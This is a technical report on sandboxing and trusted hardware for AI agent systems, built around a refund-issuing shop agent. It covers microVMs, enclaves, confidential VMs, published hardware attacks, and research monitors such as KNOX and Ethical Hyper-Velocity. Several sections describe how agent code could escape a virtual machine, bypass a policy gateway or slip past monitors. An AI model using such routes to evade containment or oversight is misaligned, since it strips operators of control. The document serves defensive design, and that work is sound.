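In a Firecracker microVM, a complete Linux kernel handles the script's system calls. KVM, the hypervisor in the host's Linux kernel, uses the processor to confine this guest kernel to its own memory. A flaw in the guest kernel may let the script take over the microVM, but the script would still be inside it.

The guest also needs a disk and usually a network, so Firecracker emulates these devices in software. The code for each device runs on the host and processes data from the guest, so a bug in it could let an attacker escape the virtual machine. The Firecracker project lists only five emulated devices, whereas general-purpose virtual machines often have dozens, some of them decades old. The project also reports that each microVM uses less than 5 MiB of extra memory and that one host can create up to 150 microVMs per second, which makes it practical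 to run a separate one for each customer or task.

| | Container | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What handles the code's system calls | Host kernel | gVisor | Guest's own Linux kernel |
| Host software the code can attack | Most of the kernel's system calls | gVisor, and through it a few system calls | KVM and five imitated devices |
| What a flaw there gives the attacker | Often the whole host | At first, a restricted process on the host | A restricted process (device flaw) or the host kernel (KVM flaw) |
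| Compatibility with Linux programs | Very high | Good, with gaps | Very high |

Engineers often rank microVMs above gVisor because the processor enforces the microVM's boundary. A microVM removes most of the ways to reach the host kernel, but that kernel remains in the trusted computing base because KVM is part of it.

Cloud providers offer both gVisor and microVMs. Google's GKE Sandbox has a microVM option, and AWS Labs documents a gVisor setup for agent-written code that limits outgoing connections to approved destinations. Docker now hosts microVMs for coding agents, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026). Microsoft released a microVM layer for general use at about the same time, as InfoQ's *Container Apps Express Reaches GA on a Newly Generally Available Sandbox Layer* (2026) reports.

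### Lambda MicroVMs

On 22 June 2026, AWS launched Lambda MicroVMs, a service for running code written by users or by AI. *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* (AWS, 2026) explains that the service uses Firecracker, which already runs more than 15 trillion Lambda functions a month. Before Firecracker, AWS isolated Lambda customers by giving each one dedicated virtual servers. The monthly figure is good evidence that Firecracker is reliable, but weaker evidence that it withstands attack, since most of those functions are presumably ordinary code not written to escape.

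A microVM can have up to 16 virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and 32 GB of disk, according to InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026). It can also preserve its state for up to eight hours. AWS's developer guide describes how an idle microVM suspends and later resumes with its memory and disk intact. This is convenient for a coding agent in the middle of a task, but any malware an attacker has installed survives too. The shop should end each microVM with the customer's session and never reuse it for another customer.

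### Why the rules and the gateway stay outside

A virtual machine isolates the programs inside it from everything outside, but it isolates them from one another no better than an ordinary computer does. Agents often need root in a microVM to install packages. If the gateway and the $50 rule were in the same microVM, code running as root could rewrite both without escaping it.

The execution layer therefore has to be split in two. The agent's script runs in the microVM, while the payments process and its credential stay outside with the API layer and the policy database. The script can connect only to the gateway.

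AWS recommends a similar division in a post that combines Lambda MicroVMs with the policy engine of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. AWS argues that without execution isolation, policies "can be circumvented at the runtime level". For instance, if the script ran on a server that also held the payment credential, it could pay an attacker directly, despite the $50 rule.

In the post's example, a coding agent builds an order-processing program in a microVM and asks the gateway to deploy it to production. The rules allow deployment only to a test environment, so the gateway refuses. The agent then asks to deploy to the test environment, and the deployment succeeds. To keep the agent from bypassing the gateway, AWS advises builders to restrict the microVM's network and block direct use of its command-line tools. The post claims "full coverage" for this arrangement, which is true only if the code has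 no other permitted connection through which a credential would work.

In this example, the agent runs inside the microVM. AWS warns on the service's product page that code running in the agent's runtime can access the agent's credentials and memory, and proposes a separate environment for that code. A malicious package in the agent's microVM might therefore send tool calls in the agent's name. The gateway would still apply its rules to those calls, but it could not distinguish them from the agent's own.

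AWS's *Using Lambda MicroVMs as a sandbox for Claude Managed Agents* describes a setup in which Anthropic hosts the agent and a separate microVM carries out its tool calls. But the microVM has permission to fetch a key for the customer's Anthropic environment from a secret store, and agent-written code in the same microVM may also be able to use that permission. An assessor should list both what the microVM is allowed to fetch and what its disk contains, and treat all of it as available to the code.

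### Nitro Sandboxes

In November 2026, AWS introduced Nitro Sandboxes, which put containers in separate virtual machines on the customer's own cloud servers. Customers who already use Kubernetes on AWS add one field to their configuration to do this, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026).

*AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) describes sandbox virtual machines that run beside a customer's cloud server. Running them inside the server would normally mean nesting one hypervisor on top of another. The customer's server, called the parent, starts the sandboxes and supplies their processor time, memory and connections. AWS's hypervisor, Nitro, keeps them apart from the parent and from each other.

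The sandboxes have two modes. Isolated mode protects the parent and neighbouring sandboxes from hostile code, so it suits the agent's script. Confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the parent's administrators and lets the sandbox prove which software it is running before it receives any secrets. In Buil and colleagues' terms, confidential mode adds a safebox to the sandbox. That added protection would matter more for the policy database.

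InfoQ calls the sandboxes Firecracker microVMs, while Vaughan-Nichols describes them as direct guests of Nitro. The difference affects the trusted computing base, because Firecracker normally relies on KVM and therefore on a Linux kernel. A builder who needs high assurance should ask AWS which components enforce the boundary.

Nitro's design supports some confidence in the sandboxes. Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, says in Vaughan-Nichols's article that the hypervisor only divides up processors and memory, while separate computers in the same enclosure handle networking and storage. Vaughan-Nichols concludes that customers can trust the sandboxes because Nitro has been in use since 2017. But the arrangement in which a parent starts and supplies its sandboxes is new, so Nitro's record provides little evidence about flaws in it.

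Stronger evidence exists for part of the hypervisor. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes a small component that controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. AWS has proved that this component keeps a virtual machine's private data secret and unaltered, and that it has no memory errors. The proofs cover the requests that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. They do not cover availability, and they assume that the hardware and the Rust compiler work correctly.

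The component runs on all servers with AWS's Graviton5 processors. Customers who use Nitro Sandboxes on other processors cannot rely on these proofs, and those on Graviton5 would still need to find out whether the proofs cover the requests that sandboxes use. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs, which would give customers evidence beyond AWS's own claims.

Virtual machines on one computer also share hardware, which can create side channels. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that two customers never use the same processor core at the same time. With one exception among its server types, they don't share the caches closest to the core either, though some smaller servers use parts of the last-level cache at different times. These rules apply between AWS customers, so they may not separate the sandboxes on one server, which all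 belong to the same AWS customer. InfoQ reports a maximum of five sandboxes per virtual processor, so sandboxes may have to take turns on a core. If the shop runs different customers' code on one server, it should ask what prevents leaks between them.

According to InfoQ, sandboxes cannot use graphics processors directly, and they get only half the computing power on servers whose cores each run two threads. Vaughan-Nichols adds that AWS charges nothing extra for the sandboxes, but a customer that needs twice as many processors will still pay more.

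### How far to rely on a virtual machine

In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits concluded from its own tests that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain an agent skilled at hacking (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*). Builders can no longer assume that an agent is contained just because it runs in a virtual machine. Firecracker has only five devices, so such an agent has much less to attack, but that does not prove that the boundary holds.

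The builder should remove every device and feature that the code doesn't need. The refund script doesn't need a display, a graphics processor, a shared clipboard or a folder shared with the host. If it only returns a number, it doesn't need a network card either. Each of these relies on host software, so removing one also leaves less software to patch.

The operator has to install patches quickly, because a capable agent may be able to exploit a published flaw before it is fixed. The host's kernel, gVisor or Firecracker, the guest kernel and the processor's built-in software all need updates. A managed service patches the host, but the customer may still be responsible for the software in the guest. A suspended microVM resumes with the old guest kernel still in its memory, so after a guest kernel patch the operator should replace saved microVMs instead of resuming them.

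The shop should also plan for the boundary to fail. If it runs its own microVMs, their host should be a separate machine with no copy of the rules, no payment credential and no administrator login for the other layers. The network should let that machine contact only the gateway among the shop's systems. Code that escapes a microVM would control the host and could read other sandboxes on it, but a refund would still need the gateway's approval.

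## Using hardware trusted execution environments: SGX, TrustZone and Nitro Enclaves

A microVM confines hostile code, but whoever controls the host can still read and change everything inside it. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor or a small hypervisor prevents the rest of the system from accessing one area of memory, and in most products the platform signs a report of the software it loaded there. A TEE therefore suits the shop's decision point and signing key, but not code written by the agent, which needs to be confined.

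### Intel SGX: an enclave inside a process

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015. An SGX enclave is an area of memory within an ordinary process. The processor blocks all access to it from the rest of the process, the kernel and the hypervisor, and encrypts the enclave's data before it leaves the chip for main memory. Wilke, in a dissertation on SGX and its successors, explains that the access rules are meant to stop software attacks and the encryption is meant to stop physical ones.

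Suppose the shop puts its decision point in an enclave inside the gateway process.

1. **Loading.** The kernel copies the decision point into the enclave page by page, and the processor adds each page to a running hash. The final hash is the enclave's measurement. If someone has changed the program's limit from $50 to $50,000, the measurement is different.
2. **Entry.** The gateway can enter the enclave only at points that the programmers declared. The decision point needs one, a function that takes the order number, the amount and the signed token.
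3. **Exit.** The enclave cannot make system calls. To read a file, it leaves the protected area and asks the gateway's ordinary code to call the kernel. If the kernel interrupts the enclave, the processor first saves the enclave's working data in protected memory and clears its registers.
4. **Sealing.** To keep data between restarts, the enclave asks the processor for a key that depends on a secret in the chip and on the enclave's identity. The enclave encrypts the data with this key and stores it on an ordinary disk. Any other enclave would get a different key, and so would the same enclave on another processor.

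The shop has to choose which identity the sealing key depends on. If it chooses the enclave's exact measurement, even a corrected version of the decision point can't open the old file. If it chooses the key with which it signs its enclaves, every enclave it has signed can open the file. In that case, the shop also has to raise the version number with each release, because SGX uses that number to stop older, faulty releases from opening data sealed by newer ones.

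For attestation, an enclave written by Intel signs the measurement with a key that Intel has certified for that machine. Anyone who steals this key can sign a false report about any enclave.

The shop has to trust Intel's processor, the processor's built-in software, the signing enclave and its own code, including its libraries. It can keep its secrets without trusting the kernel or the cloud operator, although either can refuse to run the enclave.

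Intel dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop processors with the 11th generation, in 2021, but still includes it in Xeon server processors. Early versions protected at most 128 MB of memory and checked that each value read from memory was the latest one. The server version, called Scalable SGX, protects far more memory but no longer makes this check.

### Arm TrustZone: two worlds on one processor

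TrustZone is a feature of Arm processors, and most Android phones use it. The processor switches between a normal world, where Android and its apps run, and a secure world with its own small operating system. Programs in the secure world, called trusted applications, do jobs such as storing keys and checking fingerprints. The hardware labels each memory access with the world it comes from and blocks the normal world from memory reserved for the secure world.

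The shop could hardly run its decision point in TrustZone's secure world, because device makers decide which trusted applications a phone accepts, and cloud customers don't get access to the secure world of the servers they rent. But the manager who approves larger refunds could use a phone that keeps the approval key in the secure world and uses it only after a fingerprint check.

When the manager approves a refund of $149, the shop's app requests a signature from Android. Android's kernel executes a special instruction that calls a program named the secure monitor, which saves the normal world's state and switches to the secure world. The key-storage application signs the approval, and the monitor switches back. The key never enters Android's memory. Malware in Android could still show the manager a refund of $14.90 while requesting a signature for $149, unless the secure world also controls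 the screen.

All trusted applications share the secure world. If an attacker uses a flaw in the fingerprint application to take over the secure operating system, the approval key is exposed too. The secure world can also read normal-world memory, so the attacker usually gains access to the rest of the phone.

TrustZone's base architecture defines neither a measurement of trusted applications nor a report that an outsider could verify. A phone normally checks the maker's signature on each piece of software as it starts, but the shop's server can't verify that check. To make this possible, each maker has to add a device key and software that signs statements with it. For example, Android phones can certify that a key is in protected hardware, but the server then relies on the maker's software for that claim.

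Trusted applications usually encrypt their secrets with a key derived from another key in the chip and store them in Android's ordinary files. The base architecture does not encrypt main memory. The shop has to trust the chip maker, the phone maker and the developers of the secure operating system. It may also depend on developers of other trusted applications whom it can't identify.

### AWS Nitro Enclaves: a virtual machine without a network

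AWS launched Nitro Enclaves in 2020. The customer's virtual server, called the parent, gives up some of its processors and memory, which the Nitro hypervisor uses to create a second virtual machine, the enclave. Even root on the parent cannot read the enclave's memory. The enclave has no network connection, disk or login. Its only link to the outside is a local socket to the parent, which relays any messages to other services.

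Because the enclave has no disk, it must fetch its secrets each time it starts. AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) can restrict a key's release to enclaves with a particular measurement. Open Skill Index's *implementing-aws-nitro-enclave-security* recommends this for systems that currently decrypt secrets on the parent, unless they cannot tolerate the extra delay of the local socket.

The Nitro enclave protects the decision point from the shop's own server administrators and from malware on the parent instance. It still depends entirely on AWS, which makes the hypervisor, runs the hardware and operates KMS. With SGX on a rented server, the protection at least comes from Intel rather than from the company that runs the data center.

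According to Saidi, even the most privileged AWS operators can use only audited administrative functions, none of which give access to customers' data. The security company NCC Group has reviewed this design, and AWS (2026) says its service terms make the restrictions on operators legally binding. The review and the terms give customers more assurance than a promise alone, but customers cannot inspect the system themselves.

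The customer is also responsible for some of the enclave's security. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises developers to handle random numbers, the time of day and side channels themselves. For instance, if the decision point lets approvals expire after ten minutes, it needs a clock that the parent cannot set back.

### From measurement to signing key

In this example, the decision point runs in a Nitro Enclave and signs every approval. The payments process sends money only if the signature is valid, so the gateway can't trigger a payment by forging a message. The shop stores the signing key encrypted, and only KMS can decrypt it.

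1. The shop builds the enclave's image from reviewed code. The build tool prints the image's hash, which begins with 7c1e.
2. The shop adds a condition to the key in KMS, which allows decryption only for an enclave with that hash.
3. The parent starts the enclave. The platform computes the hash itself, so the parent cannot supply a false one.
4. The decision point creates a temporary key pair and requests an attestation report. The platform signs a report that contains the hash and the temporary public key.
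5. The decision point sends the report and the encrypted signing key through the local socket, and the parent forwards them to KMS.
6. KMS verifies the signature on the report and compares the hash with the condition. It then decrypts the signing key and encrypts it again with the temporary public key.
7. The parent relays the answer but cannot read it, because the temporary private key never left the enclave. The decision point decrypts the signing key and can now approve the $35 refund on order 8812.

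If an attacker replaces the image with one that has a $50,000 limit, the hash no longer matches and KMS denies the request. Resending a recorded report doesn't help either, because only the original enclave can read KMS's response. An enclave in debug mode, which lets the parent read its output, reports a hash of zeros, so KMS denies its request too.

The weak points are outside the exchange itself. Someone who can edit the key's conditions in KMS can enter the hash of a malicious image. The machine that first created the signing key may still hold a copy. If the shop loads its rules as a signed bundle, the hash covers the program that checks the bundle but not the rules themselves.

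Repeating the exchange for every refund would be slow, because each attestation adds at least 200 milliseconds, according to *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026). Sharma's design for enforcing an agent's rules therefore attests once per period (60 seconds in a medical example) and compares hashes locally in between. It also keeps the keys that sign new policies outside the TEE, so an attacker who breaks into the TEE cannot issue new policies.

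A valid attestation report identifies the software but does not show that it behaves well. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes this point about attested certificates for agents, which prove that a trusted process is running but do not guarantee what it will do next.

The report may not identify the machine either. Attested TLS adds attestation to an ordinary encrypted connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection. None of them prevented an attack in which a client checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. With Nitro Enclaves, the report also contains the identity of the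 parent server, so the shop can add a condition on it.

### What AWS has proved about Nitro

The Nitro Isolation Engine, the verified component on AWS's Graviton5 servers, sits beneath the Nitro hypervisor. The engine controls the tables that assign physical memory to each virtual machine (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). AWS checked its proofs with Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker used for seL4. The proofs and mathematical model totaled about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and AWS now reports 330,000.

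The main theorem is functional correctness, which means the code does what its specification requires. The secrecy theorem shows that two situations differing only in one guest's private data look the same to everyone else, apart from information the guest is allowed to release. The integrity theorem shows that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of another unchanged.

Mulligan's AWS announcement says the proofs cover "all operations" of the engine, but Saidi's later AWS article limits them to the functions that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. A customer should rely on the narrower statement. Saidi also calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, although the proofs cover only the engine.

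The engine has stronger evidence for its isolation code than any other product in this section. But neither Saidi nor Mulligan lists side channels among the proved properties, and neither mentions Nitro Enclaves. An enclave is a virtual machine, so the engine probably separates it from its parent on a Graviton5 server. The shop should ask AWS whether the proofs cover the functions that reassign memory from a parent to an enclave.

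### Confidential virtual machines

A program usually needs changes to run in an SGX enclave or a Nitro Enclave. A confidential virtual machine contains a complete operating system, so existing software runs in it almost unchanged. Most recent research on protecting agents uses confidential virtual machines. For example, Sharma's design assumes Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The AgenTEE system, which Sharma calls the closest parallel to that design, uses Arm CCA.

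| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps the host out | The TDX module, Intel software in a protected processor mode | A table of memory owners that the processor checks | A small monitor program and hardware checks on memory |
| What measures the guest at the start | The TDX module | A security co-processor on the chip | The monitor program |
| Whom the customer must trust | Intel | AMD | The chip maker and the supplier of the monitor |

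Arm CCA provides much of what TrustZone lacks. It protects virtual machines, called realms, from both the host and the secure world, and Arm defines a standard attestation report.

This convenience requires including the guest's whole operating system in the trusted computing base, so a kernel flaw that an attacker can reach through the decision point's network connection may expose the signing key. The measurement also doesn't cover what happens after start-up, a gap that Parma's execution policy closes for containers.

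### Side channels and hostile answers

Foreshadow, an attack on SGX published in 2018, let a malicious operating system extract secrets from enclaves through a processor cache, according to the security company Distrust. Intel issued updates.

Confidential virtual machines have the same problem. In 2026, researchers who controlled an Intel TDX host recovered users' prompts to a language model by observing the guest's memory accesses. Intel's threat model for TDX excludes side channels of this kind.

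AMD takes a similar position on some attacks. In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, AMD considers leaks through the features that divide cache and memory bandwidth out of scope for SEV-SNP. The PowerHooK attack extracts parts of encryption keys from power readings. AMD regards it as a new way to exploit known weaknesses and points to a supported SEV-SNP configuration.

Skyfall, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, let a malicious hypervisor recover a disk-encryption key from a test machine protected by SEV-SNP. *SKYFALL* reports that the attack also reaches protected memory that the server's own firmware uses. AMD issued fixes for the attack. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD's processor update is dated 12 August and that AMD planned to give server makers the matching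 firmware in November.

The shop can reduce this risk for the signing key by using a cryptographic library whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on the key. This does not protect against attacks like Skyfall, which read the data directly.

Code in a TEE also depends on results from the untrusted system outside it. A hostile kernel can return false results to an enclave, and a program that uses them without checking may overwrite or reveal its own secrets. Researchers have called these Iago attacks since 2013. The defense is to check every result, which some SGX libraries do.

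An SGX enclave is the most exposed to its host because it relies on the host's kernel for every file and connection. A confidential virtual machine has its own kernel but still takes input from the host's virtual devices. A Nitro Enclave receives input only through its socket, and a trusted application in TrustZone receives requests from Android. In each case, the decision point should reject a refund record that lacks the database's signature.

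### Physical attacks on memory

Memory chips are separate from the processor, so someone with physical access to the server can place a device between them. Researchers published three such attacks in autumn 2025: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail.

Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains the weakness behind the first two. A server moves hundreds of gigabytes per second to and from memory, so Intel and AMD chose a fast form of encryption. With this encryption, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, and the processor stores nothing it could use to detect that a value is out of date.

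WireTap obtained the key that signs SGX reports. Battering RAM could read and change data in SGX enclaves and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

TEE.fail extended the threat to DDR5, the memory used in current servers. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment costs under $1,000 and the attack affects SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's check rated as fully up to date.

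Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier statement that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD took the same position. The Hacker News (2025) cites the Battering RAM researchers as saying that a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device that makes a DDR5 server read old data as if it were current. In the shop's case, the old data might be a record that an order has had no refunds. The parts cost $159, and an attacker can install the device in minutes. After that, the attacker needs only control of the host's software.

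DDRop affects SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. On TDX, the attacker can read a victim's memory in the default mode and forge a malicious virtual machine's report even in the stronger optional mode. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls it the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, since earlier attacks could only read data.

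These attacks add little risk to the shop's own servers if it mainly fears criminals who break into its cloud provider over the internet. They matter much more if it distrusts the provider, whose staff can open the machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by the authorities.

Stolen attestation keys are a wider problem because an attacker can take the key from a server they own and use it to sign a report for a fake decision point. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel machine would accept that report, so the shop should also check that the machine belongs to its provider.

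### Flaws in the trusted software and the processor

Serious flaws in TrustZone have often been in the secure world's software. In 2022, researchers at Tel Aviv University described errors in the key storage of Samsung's Galaxy phones that let an attacker who controlled Android extract keys that should never leave the secure world. Samsung had issued patches in August and October 2021. A similar error would expose the manager's approval key even if TrustZone's hardware worked correctly.

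TDX depends heavily on Intel's module. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-month review that examined 29 possible lines of attack and found six flaws. Three broke TDX's central security guarantee by allowing forged attestation or a takeover of the module. Intel fixed all six. A 2025 review by Google and Intel found another flaw that let the host completely take over a protected guest, and four that leaked the module's memory.

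In its February 2026 advisory, Intel (2026) rated another set of module flaws as high severity. In August, Intel (2026) announced three more that its own staff had found, in module versions up to 1.5.28 on older Xeon processors and 2.0.16 on Xeon 6. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 flaws in November, including critical ones in TDX software, and that some still had no fixes.

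StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors published in January 2026, lets a malicious hypervisor alter the execution of programs inside an SEV-SNP guest without reading their data. CISPA, the German research centre whose researchers discovered it, reports successful attacks on login software and RSA keys. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz et al., 2026) concludes that SEV-SNP cannot guarantee integrity while simultaneous multithreading, which runs two threads on one core, is on.

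AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw as low severity on one scale and medium on a newer one. These ratings seem mild for an attack that can bypass a login, partly because the attacker must control the host. A customer who bought SEV-SNP for protection against the host should give that requirement less weight. AMD released the first fixes in mid-2025, before publication. CISPA lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 designs as vulnerable, while AMD lists its first two generations of EPYC server processors, which lack SEV-SNP, as unaffected.

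Three other attacks of 2026 interfere with the components that set up or manage SEV-SNP's protection. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) and *Staleus* (2026) both describe how a malicious host could read and change a guest's memory using software alone. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* report that by April Google had fixed its own servers against a flaw matching the description of Fabricked.

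*Mior* (2026) achieves the same effect and can also produce a valid report for a malicious virtual machine. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on one Zen 5 server. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. AMD's threat model treats both as untrusted, so SEV-SNP should have withstood the attack. The Hacker News reports that AMD has a firmware fix dated 12 August and plans to give server makers the rest of the fix in December.

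| Attack | Shown on | Access needed | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow, 2018 | SGX | Control of the operating system | Updates |
| Galaxy key storage, 2022 | TrustZone software on some Samsung phones | Control of Android | Patches in 2021 |
| WireTap, 2025 | SGX with DDR4 | Physical | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical | Out of scope |
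| StackWarp, 2026 | SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Updates from mid-2025 |
| DDRop, 2026 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Brief physical access and control of the host | Researchers informed Intel and AMD in advance |
| Skyfall, 2026 | SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Update in August, firmware due in November |
| Mior, 2026 | SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Update in August, firmware due in December |

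None of these attacks targeted Nitro Enclaves, which do not rely on SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP for isolation. But AWS keeps its Nitro machines in its own data centres, so researchers cannot buy one and take it apart as they can an Intel or AMD server. The lack of published attacks is therefore weaker evidence that Nitro is secure than it would be for a product anyone can test.

A broken TEE is no worse than having none. Mior points out that breaking a TEE gives an attacker nothing new against ordinary virtual machines, which already trust their host. The danger is that the shop relies on the TEE and drops other protections, for example by moving its signing key to a provider it would not otherwise trust.

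### Requiring a patched machine

An attestation report also gives the versions of the processor's built-in software, so the shop can refuse to release its key to an unpatched machine. The shop must raise the minimum version it accepts with each fix. For a flaw disclosed in February 2025, Google Cloud gave 219 as the lowest safe microcode version on its SEV-SNP machines. For StackWarp, AMD requires at least 222 (DE in hexadecimal) on one type of EPYC 7003 processor. A rule the shop wrote in 2025 and never updated could therefore accept a machine that is vulnerable to StackWarp.

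The minimums also differ between chips. On the Milan-X version of the same processor series, the minimum for StackWarp is 0x47 (71 in decimal), so a single threshold for all machines would reject safe ones or accept vulnerable ones. The shop needs a separate minimum for each type of processor its provider uses, and someone has to check the makers' bulletins every month. SEV-SNP also lets a customer refuse to start a guest on a machine with simultaneous multithreading enabled.

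## Which layers of an agent system have been put in trusted hardware

Researchers have published TEE designs for each of the shop's layers. They differ mainly in what they protect against. Some protect an agent from the machine that hosts it, some protect users from a dishonest developer, and a few also protect the system from the agent. Nearly all are research prototypes, and three of the six main designs below have never run with their full hardware protection.

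### Sealing the router between the agent and its model

The shop's agent sends each customer's message to a language model, which returns the next tool call. Many agents reach the model through a router, a service that offers several model providers at one address. The router decrypts everything that passes through it, so its operator can read customers' messages, copy any keys they contain or change a $35 refund on order 8812 to $50. The agent can't distinguish the altered call from the model's own, and the shop's gateway approves it because $50 is within the limit.

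*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a router called AEGIS whose operator cannot do this. Only the code that handles message contents runs in a Nitro Enclave. Logins, account selection and billing stay on the operator's ordinary server.

1. A small program on the client's machine checks the enclave's attestation report against the expected code and the certificate of the current connection. It sends nothing until the check succeeds.
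2. The enclave decrypts the request and asks the server which provider account to use. The server replies with a provider's name and the account's key, but has no way to supply a network address.
3. The enclave looks up the provider's address in a list inside its own measured image and forwards the request unchanged.
4. The enclave returns the model's answer unchanged and gives the server only status and billing data, such as the amount of text processed.

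The relay has 851 lines of code, so a client can read all of it before trusting its hash. The client must also trust the enclave's operating system and AWS's hypervisor. Xie and colleagues tested whether a review would catch a dishonest relay by planting ten errors in the code and giving it to two coding agents. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten.

Four kinds of attack that worked on an ordinary router failed against AEGIS. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, of which the enclave accounted for 2.0. But the operator still sees the size and timing of messages, and an observer can sometimes use these to reconstruct the text of an answer.

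Xie and colleagues assume the provider and the model are honest and write that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". If a customer's message misleads the model into proposing a $50 refund, AEGIS delivers that proposal intact.

AEGIS also covers only the route to the model. The shop's own gateway must interpret requests and apply rules, so it would need more trusted code than a relay that changes nothing. On the route to the tools, an attacker might pose as the payment service. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of TEEs for agents, reports that tool servers using the Model Context Protocol are trivial to impersonate without hardware-backed attestation. The survey describes AttestMCP, a protocol extension that authenticates messages and attests what each server can do.

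### Enforcing rules while the model writes

Sharma's Ethical Hyper-Velocity puts the decision point and the enforcement point in a trusted execution environment (TEE). Policy administration and the signing keys stay outside the TEE. Auditing also happens outside, where independent systems check the signed records that the TEE produces.

The enforcement point acts before the model finishes writing a tool call. A language model writes one small piece of text, called a token, at a time, and scores every possible next token before choosing one. Ethical Hyper-Velocity turns the rules into a grammar of permitted actions and sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, so its probability is zero. If a customer has already received $35 for order 8812, the shop could compile a grammar that allows at most $15 more. The model could then not write a request for $20.

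The evidence for the design comes from a small mathematical model with three possible actions and a handful of policy versions. A program explored all 324 distinct states of the model, and no forbidden action got through. Sharma has not measured the system's speed on TEE hardware, so the target of less than a millisecond per check is untested. The paper is inconsistent about where the scores are changed. Its architecture diagram puts this step inside the TEE, but its discussion of performance puts it on the graphics processor, which the diagram labels untrusted. If the graphics processor changed the scores, a hostile host might be able to skip that step.

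An attacker running code inside the TEE could let any action through without signing new rules, because, as Sharma accepts, such an attacker compromises the token filter. The outside auditors might not notice, since their records come from the same TEE. Sharma nevertheless argues that a break-in at the enforcement point would block all actions, because the attacker could not sign new rules.

Rule changes can also take effect late. In Sharma's medical example, with one-minute periods and 500,000 actions an hour, up to 8,194 actions could follow the old rule after a new one arrives, unless someone forces an immediate update.

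Attestation does not show that the rules are right, even when everything works. Sharma assumes that the grammar expresses what its writers intended. A harmful action that fits the grammar goes ahead and is recorded as compliant.

### KNOX and the origin of a policy

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a test environment in which regulators can examine an agent before its release without seeing the developer's model. The environment runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine, together with an NVIDIA graphics processor that protects its own memory. KNOX writes a new policy for every request.

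1. A planning model reads the user's request before the agent has seen any outside content. It lists the exact tool calls it expects, in order and with their values.
2. KNOX derives the system calls and files that those tools need. It then produces an attestation that ties the finished policy to the request.
3. A second model carries out the task and reads outside content, such as web pages and emails.
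4. A monitor compares each tool call with the next one on the list and blocks any that differ.
5. KNOX adds every action and decision to a chain of hashes, and one hardware report covers the whole chain. Regulators can check it later without access to the machine.

Duddu and colleagues tested three models on mock versions of 40 applications, such as Gmail and Slack, whose tools returned placeholder answers. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan, as an exact comparison should. KNOX added less than 1% to the running time, excluding the overhead of the TEE itself.

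A separate language model, which judges whether a disclosure of personal data complies with European or US privacy law, was less reliable. It blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the three models but only 81.8% of those by the third. It also did not allow 4% to 10% of the lawful ones. The attestation identifies the judge but does not show that its judgments are correct.

The monitor cannot detect system calls that a tool makes while it runs, so KNOX relies on the kernel filters seccomp and Landlock for those. In 100 test cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of forbidden actions, and the monitor and kernel filters together stopped all of them. But the hardware report doesn't show that KNOX installed the filters. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it for future work. So their later statement that a regulator can confirm the kernel enforced the network rules is too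 strong.

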